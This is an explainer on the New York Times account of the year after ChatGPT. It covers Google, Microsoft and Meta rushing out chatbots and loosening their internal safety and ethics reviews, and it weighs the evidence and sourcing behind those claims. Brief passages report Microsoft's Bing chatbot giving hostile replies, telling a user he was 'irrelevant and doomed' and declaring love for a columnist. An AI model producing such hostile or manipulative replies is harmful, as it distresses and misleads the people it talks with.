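# "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever": the New York Times account of the year after ChatGPT

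## What is the article, and what does it claim?

"Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever" is a long report by Karen Weise, Cade Metz, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac, published in The New York Times on 5 December 2023. It covers the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation, on 30 November 2022. During that year Google, Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook, hurried to release artificial intelligence (AI) products, and the reporters argue that the companies became less cautious as they did so. The article also has the headline "Big Tech Muscles In: The 12 Months That Changed Silicon Valley Forever", which appears above an extract of its central passage on the blog New Savanna (2023).

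The article was part of a series. In *Who Controls AI?*, a newsletter for Mother Jones, Corn (2023) counts four parts and connects them to the then-recent fight at OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Weise and Metz, in *A.I.'s big year*, their newsletter summarizing the series, some directors worried that Altman was not being honest with them and no longer trusted him to put safety first. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, large investors pressured the board, and after five days it gave in and reinstated him.

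The first part, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reprinted, covers older quarrels among the people who founded the AI laboratories. The third is about governments and is almost certainly the piece that Picciano excerpted, *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms*. The fourth is probably the account of the boardroom fight by Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023), *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That makes the article on the race the second part. Before readers get to ChatGPT, they have already learned that the men who said they feared AI most kept splitting off to build it themselves, adding a competitor each time. The reporters present ChatGPT as speeding up a competition that was already under way.

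### The companies in late 2022

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk with such a model. A company can own a good model for years without offering a chatbot, and most of the article's story takes place between having the model and releasing the chatbot.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Altman later turned it into a commercial operation. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) dates Microsoft's investment in OpenAI from 2019 and notes that Microsoft was building AI products of its own at the same time. OpenAI also had to rent its computing power from Microsoft alone, as Thurrott reported in *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*. Microsoft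 was therefore OpenAI's investor and supplier, and to some extent its rival. It also owned Bing, a search engine far smaller than Google's.

Google had the longest record in the field. It bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the software design on which the new models depend. The public could try its conversational model, LaMDA, only in a limited version. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, but few people cared. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe". These details come from a January 2023 Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

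All three large companies had some form of internal review, in which they checked their own products for harm, error, bias or legal risk before release. Google described its procedure in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. A product team could request a review before a launch, though the description leaves unclear whether one was required. Reviewers rated the risk of harm, then approved the product, approved it with conditions, or rejected it. Applications that might affect several product areas went to a council of senior research, product and business leaders for a final decision. Google said it had done thousands of these reviews since 2019 and had more than 200 employees working full time on responsible practices.

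Microsoft had written rules too. Its Responsible AI Standard, presented in June 2022, requires teams to complete an impact assessment and report any "sensitive use" to a central office (Microsoft, 2022). At Meta, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicizing their work, including how outsiders might misinterpret it. Some projects were also reviewed by public relations staff and by compliance experts responsible for keeping the company within a 2011 agreement with the FTC on user data.

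These reviews protected the company's reputation as well as the public. A firm that loosened them might be accepting more harm to its users or only more embarrassment for itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### The argument in steps

Weise and her colleagues start from the premise that the big companies were not behind in research. All of them had systems at some stage of development that ran on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, had told the Post in January that the technology under ChatGPT was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. But Riedl added that OpenAI had let the public use its models and rate the answers for two years, and had trained the models on those ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google and Meta had not released most of their systems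 to the public, so they had done much less of this training. Part of their lateness may be due to that lack of practice, whatever their fears.

The reporters nonetheless attribute the delay to the companies' fear of "rogue chatbots, and economic and legal mayhem". Microsoft had already taken down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after releasing it, because users provoked it into racist abuse. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a tool for summarizing science, after three days in November 2022. Google had a further reason to hesitate, as The Philadelphia Inquirer story explains. A single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google may also be liable for a harmful or plagiarized answer in a way that it is not for somebody else's web page. So a good deal of the companies' "caution" was ordinary commercial prudence rather than concern for the public.

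Then ChatGPT succeeded, to the surprise of the people who made it. OpenAI employees called it a "low key research preview". Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, predicted on the eve of the launch that it would get at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. More than a million people used it in five days, and more than 100 million within a few weeks.

ChatGPT's popularity changed how executives at three other companies viewed risk. They learned that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, at least from a young company; a Google employee told the Post that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for". Waiting also looked riskier now that a rival already had the users. From then on the companies were in a race, in which each one speeds up because it expects the others to gain from being first. Executives only need to believe in a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from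 releasing a new kind of product before others do, for this to happen, whether or not anyone has shown that the advantage exists.

The last step is a change of priorities. The article says the instinct "to be first or biggest or richest" took over, and turning AI into products that people could use came before other aims. It describes leaders who set this new course and "pulled their employees along with them". The Post's reporting from January doesn't fit this account well, because it shows some employees pushing their companies in that direction. At Meta, employees were circulating memos that urged the company to speed up its approval process. At Google, engineers had for years sent memos proposing chat functions for search, and several of the best researchers had left to found companies where they could release what they built.

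### How much the article claims

The most important sentence in the article is about safety. The reporters write that the companies had "not ignored" their worries about safety, or about machines that might rebel against their builders, but had "shunted aside" both, at least for a time. This does not imply that any company abolished its reviews. The sentence would be true if a company still reviewed every product but its executives gave the reviewers less time or overruled them more often. The reporters also write that the old fears no longer mattered "as much", a comparison with the year before.

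Readers soon lost these qualifications. Corn quotes the passage in full, then says in his own voice that the companies "no longer considered the need for guardrails". This claim is much stronger, and it would be false if even one review process with some power to delay a launch had survived. The reporters' claim is harder to refute, but also harder to test, because testing it requires knowing how much weight the worries carried before.

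The article is also imprecise about which worries it means. It refers to "safety" and to machines that turn on their makers. In their newsletter, Weise and Metz make the same claim about different worries, that the chatbots were inaccurate or biased. The reviews described above dealt mostly with inaccuracy and bias, along with privacy and legal exposure. Evidence that those reviews were hurried would therefore support the newsletter's version fairly directly, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone at these companies had set aside a fear of losing control of AI.

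The article's claim also doesn't cover consequences, so a reader can accept all of it and still think that the products did little damage, or that releasing them early was the best way to find their faults, which was OpenAI's stated philosophy.

### Where the evidence comes from

The broad story was not new in December 2023. The Post had published most of it ten months earlier, based on accounts from six current and former employees of Google and Meta. A week before the Times article, Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) reported that every technology giant had begun to reorganize itself around generative AI. The Times added more evidence, drawing on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, corporate documents and audio recordings. The first part of the series gives the same number of interviews, so the figure probably covers the whole series and not this article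 alone.

Documents and recordings are the best of this material because they preserve what people wrote or said before anyone knew how things would turn out. The newsletter quotes an email in which a Microsoft executive told colleagues that speed was "even more important than ever". The email is good evidence of what that executive wanted, but it doesn't show whether the people who received it then skipped a check.

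The article relies on interviews to establish people's motives, but interviews are weaker evidence of motive than of other things. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' strategy and, two years later, to recall it. Of the later accounts, 58 percent disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden attributed to bad memory or a wish to make past behaviour look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reviewed the same study and were less pessimistic, arguing that recollections are usable if the instrument that collects them is reliable enough. This supports the article only somewhat, because a reporter's interview is not a calibrated questionnaire. The article's accounts are more credible because the events were recent and the reporters had documents to check people's memories against.

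The people who talked also had something to gain. An executive at a company that ChatGPT had overtaken would much rather say "we had the technology and were being careful" than "we could not make a product people liked", and LeCun's remark about BlenderBot is a public example of the first explanation. An employee who lost an argument over a launch has reason to remember it as a defeat for safety. People at OpenAI look better if the launch was an innocent surprise. None of this makes the accounts false, and some of these interests conflict, which helps a reporter who interviews all sides.

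Many of the 80 people interviewed are unnamed. Dean Baquet, then the executive editor of the Times, told the newsroom in a 2016 memo, which Poynter (2016) printed in full, that anonymity was "a last resort" and that at least one editor must know who the source is. He conceded that readers suspect unnamed people of using anonymity to push an agenda. The usual remedy, which the Ethics and Journalism Initiative recommends in *Best Practices*, is to tell readers how a source knows something, such as from reading the minutes or seeing a filing. The article cites its 80 interviews for its most general claim, that the old fears stopped mattering as much, which is too broad for such a description. Readers cannot work out how many of the 80 were at Google or Meta, or how many were in the room when executives decided on a launch.

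Eighty interviews can establish that a meeting took place or that someone gave an order, but not how common a view was among many thousands of employees or what the companies would have done without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told the Post that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022 anyway. Lemoine is an odd source because he also came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. But if he was right about the plan, ChatGPT changed the timing of Google's entry more than the decision to enter.

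The reporters interviewed executives and researchers, and a "Who's Who" of the field published with the series suggests what a history told through company leaders tends to miss. The list named twelve men, most of them founders, executives or investors, and no women. VentureBeat objected above all to the absence of Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, the image collection on which much of the progress in computer vision rested. The article's four reporters were not responsible for the list, which J. Edward Moreno compiled, according to the petition *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*. Such a history also tends to miss the people whose job was to object. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her over a paper that criticized large language models. She told the Post that if Google was now sidelining its responsible AI staff, this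 did not necessarily mean they had lost power, because the people who gave warnings had never had any: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

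## How did one chatbot change the plans of Google, Microsoft and Meta?

### OpenAI's "low key research preview"

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a more capable model that it released the following March. ChatGPT ran on an older model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022. In its launch post OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the program's strengths and weaknesses. It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong.

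OpenAI also had a competitive motive for releasing ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was building a chatbot, and they didn't want to come second. Anthropic did not release its chatbot, Claude, until March 2023. The programmer Simon Willison took a similar point from a New York Times story of early 2023, writing in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged.

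Few people at OpenAI treated the launch as a big decision. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that it had happened, according to the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quotes. Staff who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Helen Toner, a board member at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the directors learned of it from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). The launch post describes safety work, including training against harmful answers and a filter for unsafe content, but the board had no chance to object to the launch.

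The familiar figure of 100 million users is less reliable than it seems. The bank UBS estimated monthly active users in January 2023 from data by the analytics firm Similarweb, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Two people who knew the internal figures gave the Times a much lower number, more than 30 million users after two months. Willison trusted the lower number more, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. The difference hardly mattered to the companies watching, since either number was enormous for a product that OpenAI had barely advertised.

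### Google

Google had a chatbot years before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, an engineer named Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project called Meena. Google described Meena in a 2020 paper, and the team then asked to release a limited version, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project.

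Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the program LaMDA. They tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 and dropped the idea when his views caused a row inside the company.

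At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether LaMDA was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that the company had to act more conservatively than a small startup because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Dean and Pichai also worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less, according to Gizmodo. The worry had some basis, since people who used tools built on LaMDA's technology told the Journal that the tools had recommended restaurants that did not exist.

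That same month Nico Grant and Cade Metz, who later co-wrote the article with two colleagues, reported in the Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", meaning that a rival's product was an emergency that overrode other plans. Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of a later Wired account. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

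Google announced the result, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to present its own chatbot. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement. That was about as close as the company came to saying publicly that its standard had changed. It had refused outside researchers access to a predecessor of Bard, but now it was giving Bard to outside testers and speeding up its approval process. The program had changed since then, though, and Google said it had become safer and more accurate.

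In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters pointed this out on 8 February, the day Google showed Bard at an event in Paris. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen almost 8 percent by the close, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake". It probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because the Paris event also disappointed people who had hoped for an answer to Microsoft. Investors may have sold as much because Google looked slow as because it looked careless, and those problems are hard to fix together, since releasing products faster leaves less time to check them.

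### Microsoft

Microsoft was worried about falling behind in AI before ChatGPT existed. In June 2019 (the date is from Jeffrey, *Microsoft's multibillion dollar investment in OpenAI came from fear of falling behind*), its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent a long email about OpenAI to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google later made a heavily redacted copy public. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of rivals' early AI efforts, according to Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he became "very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own language models because its infrastructure wasn't good enough, and he estimated that the company was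 several years behind. Nadella copied in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and replied that this was why he wanted "to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

The much larger investment also began before ChatGPT. In April 2022, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Nadella wrote in an email at the time that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had let a young Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers. He told the court that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one.

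Even the plan for Bing seems to predate the launch. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, told Reuters that advances his team saw in the summer of 2022 had emboldened the company to go ahead (Dastin, 2023, *Microsoft packs Bing search engine, Edge browser with AI*). His claim is believable, although an executive has an obvious reason to deny copying a rival's hit. The technology he described came from Microsoft's own partner, and the money was already on its way.

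On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing, with a chatbot that ran on a more powerful OpenAI model than ChatGPT's. Microsoft officials said the program might still state falsehoods. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* quotes Nadella as saying that "a race starts today". Fortune (2023) reported that he also said he wanted people to know "we made them [Google] dance".

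In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors that afternoon, executives valued digital advertising at more than $500 billion a year, with about 40 percent of that in search, so each percentage point of the search market was worth about $2 billion. Hood added that Microsoft's small share let it experiment and ship features quickly. Google, with its much larger search business, did not have that advantage. In the last quarter of 2022, it took in $42.6 billion from search and related business, Dastin noted, compared with Microsoft's $3.2 billion from search and news advertising.

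Within days, users had drawn hostile and disturbing replies from the Bing chatbot, including declarations of love for a Times columnist. Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot available, whereas it had taken Tay down. Tay's outbursts were arguably worse, but the comparison still suggests that the company had become more willing to tolerate embarrassment.

### Meta

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta put up a public demonstration of Galactica, a model that its researchers had trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Scientists soon got it to write fluent articles full of false statements and invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down. ChatGPT had the same fault but became a hit. The reception differed partly because Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where a made-up reference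 defeats the purpose, while OpenAI had promised very little.

Meta then took a different route from Google and Microsoft. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered researchers the trained parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Researchers had to apply for access case by case and could not use the models commercially. Touvron and colleagues at Meta, who built the models, reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, on most tests. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the parameters on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them.

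In July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, as an open release, meaning that anyone could download the model's parameters, run it and change it. Businesses could use it for free unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that kept it from Meta's largest rivals. Axios reported that Meta hoped the open release would stop any rival from controlling AI the way Apple and Google control smartphones. An open release also removes a safeguard that the other companies kept. Meta cannot recall a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it, whereas Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations after the chatbot misbehaved.

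Meta's work on LLaMA also began before ChatGPT was released. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing LLaMA used about 2,000 processors for roughly five months, so they must have begun by around September 2022. ChatGPT may well explain why Meta went from sharing models with researchers to giving them to businesses within five months. Another possible explanation is the leak, which left Meta with less to protect.

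### Why a single launch moved all three

All three companies already had the technology, and two of them had plans. ChatGPT showed them publicly, at OpenAI's expense, that people would put up with a chatbot's faults. Pichai could see the user numbers, and he knew that Nadella had seen them too and knew Google had. An internal test with equally good results would have shown Google that chatbots were popular, but not that its competitors were about to act on that.

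ChatGPT's launch changed Google's plans the most, from withholding a chatbot to rushing one out. Microsoft had already bet on the technology, and the launch gave it proof that the bet was good and a reason to hurry. Meta had no search engine to defend, but it did not want to depend on another company's AI. *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023) holds Nadella mostly responsible for the pace, arguing that his strategy forced Google to scramble. The order of events only partly supports this. Google was in its code red weeks before Microsoft showed the new Bing, but the timing of Bard's announcement is hard to explain without Microsoft's event the next day.

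### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies can both cut their reviews even though both would prefer that neither did.

Companies A and B are each about to release a chatbot, and each can give it a full internal review or a short one. If they launch at the same time, they split the market and get 5 points each. If one does a short review while the other does a full one, it launches first and takes 3 points from its rival. A short review also carries a 10 percent chance of a public error that loses the company 20 points, an average loss of 2. In the table, A's points come first.

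| | B does a full review | B does a short review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does a full review | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A does a short review | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Suppose B does a full review. Then A gets 5 by doing the same and 6 by cutting its review short. If B does a short review, A gets 2 by being thorough and 3 by hurrying. So A does better with a short review whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 3 points each when they could have had 5. Nobody in the example is reckless or even mistaken about the risk. (Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.)

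The result depends on whether the gain from being first (3) is larger than the average loss from errors (2). If the chance of an error doubles to 20 percent, the average loss rises to 4, and a full review becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The same happens if the average loss stays at 2 but being first is worth only 1 point.

The example also treats the companies as identical, but Google and Microsoft were not. Suppose Google loses 4 points on average from errors, because it has more reputation to lose. It gains only 1 point from being first, since it already has most of the market, but loses 6 from being late. If Microsoft waits, Google gets 5 by waiting too and 2 by hurrying. If Microsoft hurries, Google gets −1 by waiting and 1 by hurrying. Google's best choice is now to do whatever Microsoft does. This fits the history better than the symmetrical version, because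 Google held LaMDA back until a rival had a popular chatbot, and then rushed. It also means that one company with little to lose can start the race.

Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after the mistake in its advertisement, even though the error seemed very costly and might have been expected to send the company back to longer reviews. Perhaps its executives thought the loss would be temporary, or perhaps they thought the share price fell because investors saw Google as late. Anyone checking the advertisement could have caught the mistake in a few minutes, so skipping that check saved little time.

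The evidence for a first-mover advantage in search is poor. About half a year after the launch, Microsoft had gained no market share from Bing's chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped bing chat for search* (2023). Testifying in the Google antitrust case, Nadella attributed his February optimism to "exuberance". He had a motive to play down Bing, because the case against Google was stronger if nobody could compete with it, but the evidence of flat market share doesn't depend on his testimony. Google came late but caught up. By 2025 its models were among the top-ranked on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, as Quartz noted. Pichai had told his staff in February 2023 that some of Google's most successful products were not the first of their kind.

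Microsoft may have gained elsewhere, in cloud computing. In October 2023 it reported that its cloud business had grown by 29 percent, while Google's grew by 22 percent and disappointed investors. Meyer credits Microsoft's growth partly to demand for AI features, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one quarter. The companies also had to decide in the winter of 2022–23, before any of these results existed.

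The points in the table count only the companies' gains and losses. They leave out the harm when a chatbot misleads a user and no newspaper reports it, and the benefit when someone gets a useful product three months sooner.

### Is "arms race" the right phrase?

The phrase "arms race" partly fits what happened. In the example, both companies give up their safety margin and neither gets ahead, much as two states can double their armies without either becoming safer.

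Lux Capital, an investment firm, argued against the phrase "arms race" in a 2023 newsletter. In a true arms race, the firm argued, somebody is trying to defeat your product, as spammers try to defeat a search engine, so you can never stop improving it. Chatbots mostly have no such enemy, because their users want them to work. At some point they will be "good enough" that further improvement hardly matters to most users, which gives free, open models a chance to catch up.

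The prediction has held up badly, since companies in late 2026 still compete hard to build the most capable model. The distinction is sound, but it concerns chatbots and their users, while the Times article is about companies and their competitors. The newsletter grants that those companies compete, and they can shorten their reviews without having an enemy, just as two newspapers chasing the same story may both skip a phone call.

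A better objection is that companies are free to stay out of the race. A state that refuses to arm may be conquered, but Apple released no chatbot in 2023 and still ended the year as the most valuable technology company, as Axios pointed out. Competing companies can also do well at the same time. On the day Microsoft presented the new Bing, its shares rose 4.2 percent and Alphabet's rose 4.6 percent. Competitors do business with each other too. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for the release of Llama 2, and Google invested in Anthropic while competing with it.

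"Race" describes the events well enough. "Arms" adds the idea that whoever slows down will be destroyed, which is convenient for an executive who wants to move faster. Apple's year suggests that this idea was false, at least over twelve months and for a company with other things to sell. Google was in a harder position because the threatened product paid for everything else.

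## Did the companies set their safety checks aside?

### Google's faster reviews

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, a panel of Google executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss the company's AI plans. The Times reported this in January 2023, relying mostly on a slide presentation its reporters had seen, and Khaleej Times reprinted the story. According to the slides, Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. Google would also find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

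Google's search chatbot still had to get facts right and avoid misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without expecting to prevent it. In Google's own analysis, its tools for spotting hateful, sexual or violent content performed worse than OpenAI said its tools did. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, replied that the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe". The slides are strong evidence of what Google intended because they were for its own use, but they can't show how much faster the reviews became.

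*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in April and reprinted by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Google scores each product in several categories before release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary for the sake of speed. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", she said. She was telling reviewers to expect a lower passing mark. The scale is Google's own, so outsiders cannot tell how many more biased answers a score of 80 percent allows than a score of 99.

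Google then asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post.

In March 2023 two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the launch, the Times reported the next month, citing two people familiar with the process. The story is available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The two people said Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to a group of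 senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

These accounts conflict over how severe the risks were, and nobody outside Google can settle that without both versions of the document. They conflict much less over the recommendation. Gennai said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. Google's published procedure allowed reviewers to reject a product. If Gennai was right about the rules for experiments, Google had removed that power by calling Bard an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's faults if it was called an experiment.

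Sending the decision to senior leaders followed the published procedure. But the leaders already knew what Pichai, the chief executive, wanted. After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the review council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording the Times reviewed. According to her, Walker said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is strong evidence of pressure from the top, because Gennai was speaking to colleagues and had no obvious reason to make her company look bad.

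Google's reviews had gaps even before ChatGPT came out. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Research papers, however, had to be reviewed. In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing that the biggest models carry unusual privacy and security risks.

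Google told the Times that it had limited Bard's first release because of the internal debates. Both Google and Microsoft said they had built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gennai's group also continued its reviews and did more than 500 in 2023, including Bard's, according to a Google report cited in a January 2024 Wired story that OODA Loop excerpted.

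### Warnings and dismissals at Microsoft

The warnings came earlier at Microsoft, where ethicists and other employees wrote in several documents around May 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of society. The Times described the documents in its April 2023 story, which drew on internal papers and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Five of its sources said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Three said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people had access to the data, and that linking the chatbot to Bing's search results had made it more accurate.

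Microsoft did test the technology. In the summer of 2022, it assigned a team to work with OpenAI and assess the model without added safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). The team found that the model could repeat stereotypes and invent convincing falsehoods, and the company then worked on ways to measure and reduce these harms. Microsoft published this account five days before it presented the new Bing, when it had good reason to sound careful. Still, a company can receive a warning, add a safeguard and launch without having skipped a review. The chatbot's behavior in February plainly showed that the safeguards were not good enough.

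Microsoft may have been warned about that behaviour. On 23 November 2022, a user wrote on its support forum that a Microsoft chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Users in India seem to have had access to an early version of the Bing chatbot, and a Microsoft spokesperson appeared to confirm to Futurism that the company had been testing it.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam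 Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, also says that the test lacked the board's approval. The two accounts could share sources, since OpenAI's former directors had reason to talk about the test. If both are right, the Indian test is the clearest case of a company bypassing a safety check, clearer than anything reporters found at Google.

Microsoft also broke up a team that helped designers apply its AI principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported in March 2023 that the ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a meeting after the reorganization, audio of which Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice president, explained the change by saying that the pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very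 high speed" was "very very high". He declined an employee's request to reconsider but promised that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Microsoft dismissed the remaining members on 6 March 2023.

In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Crampton replied that the final cut affected seven people and that the company had moved other members into product teams, where their expertise would be closer to the work. She wrote that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The central Office of Responsible AI remained. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people across the company at the time, so ordinary cost-cutting may partly explain the dismissals.

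Moving ethics staff into product teams lets them change a design early, but it also puts them under managers who have a launch date to meet. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Fortune that Microsoft's arrangements were "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center. Headcounts don't settle the matter, since 350 people who can't delay a product may achieve less than seven who can. The ethics and society team seems to have had little power to delay products. In 2022 it proposed that Bing's image generator refuse prompts naming living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool without adopting the idea, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

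The email on speed that Weise and Metz quote in their newsletter came from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, and the Times had already reported it in April 2023. He also wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product "is the long-term winner just because ...". The email shows that at least one senior person believed in a first-mover advantage. But Schillace sent it in March 2023, after Microsoft had opened Bing's chatbot to users, so it cannot explain that launch. He was also writing about faults that can be fixed, so his argument does not rule out stopping to worry about those that can't.

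### Meta's memos

The evidence about Meta is thin. The Post's January 2023 account of the memos calling for faster approval came from a single employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always looked for efficient reviews but that "the priority is to make the right decisions". The memos don't show that Meta granted the request, which came from some of its employees, whereas at Google and Microsoft the pressure came from the chief executives. Meta may have applied a looser standard when it released Llama 2 that July, but the memos don't prove that it did.

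### Which worries lost ground

Nearly all this evidence concerns harm from what chatbots tell people. Gennai's group had documented that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others online. After Bing's launch, Microsoft's ethics team worried that users would depend on the chatbot too much or mistake it for a human. Google's slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks, which are dangers to Google at least as much as to anyone else. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, a commentary from January 2023, lists similar harms, including misinformation, bias and fraud.

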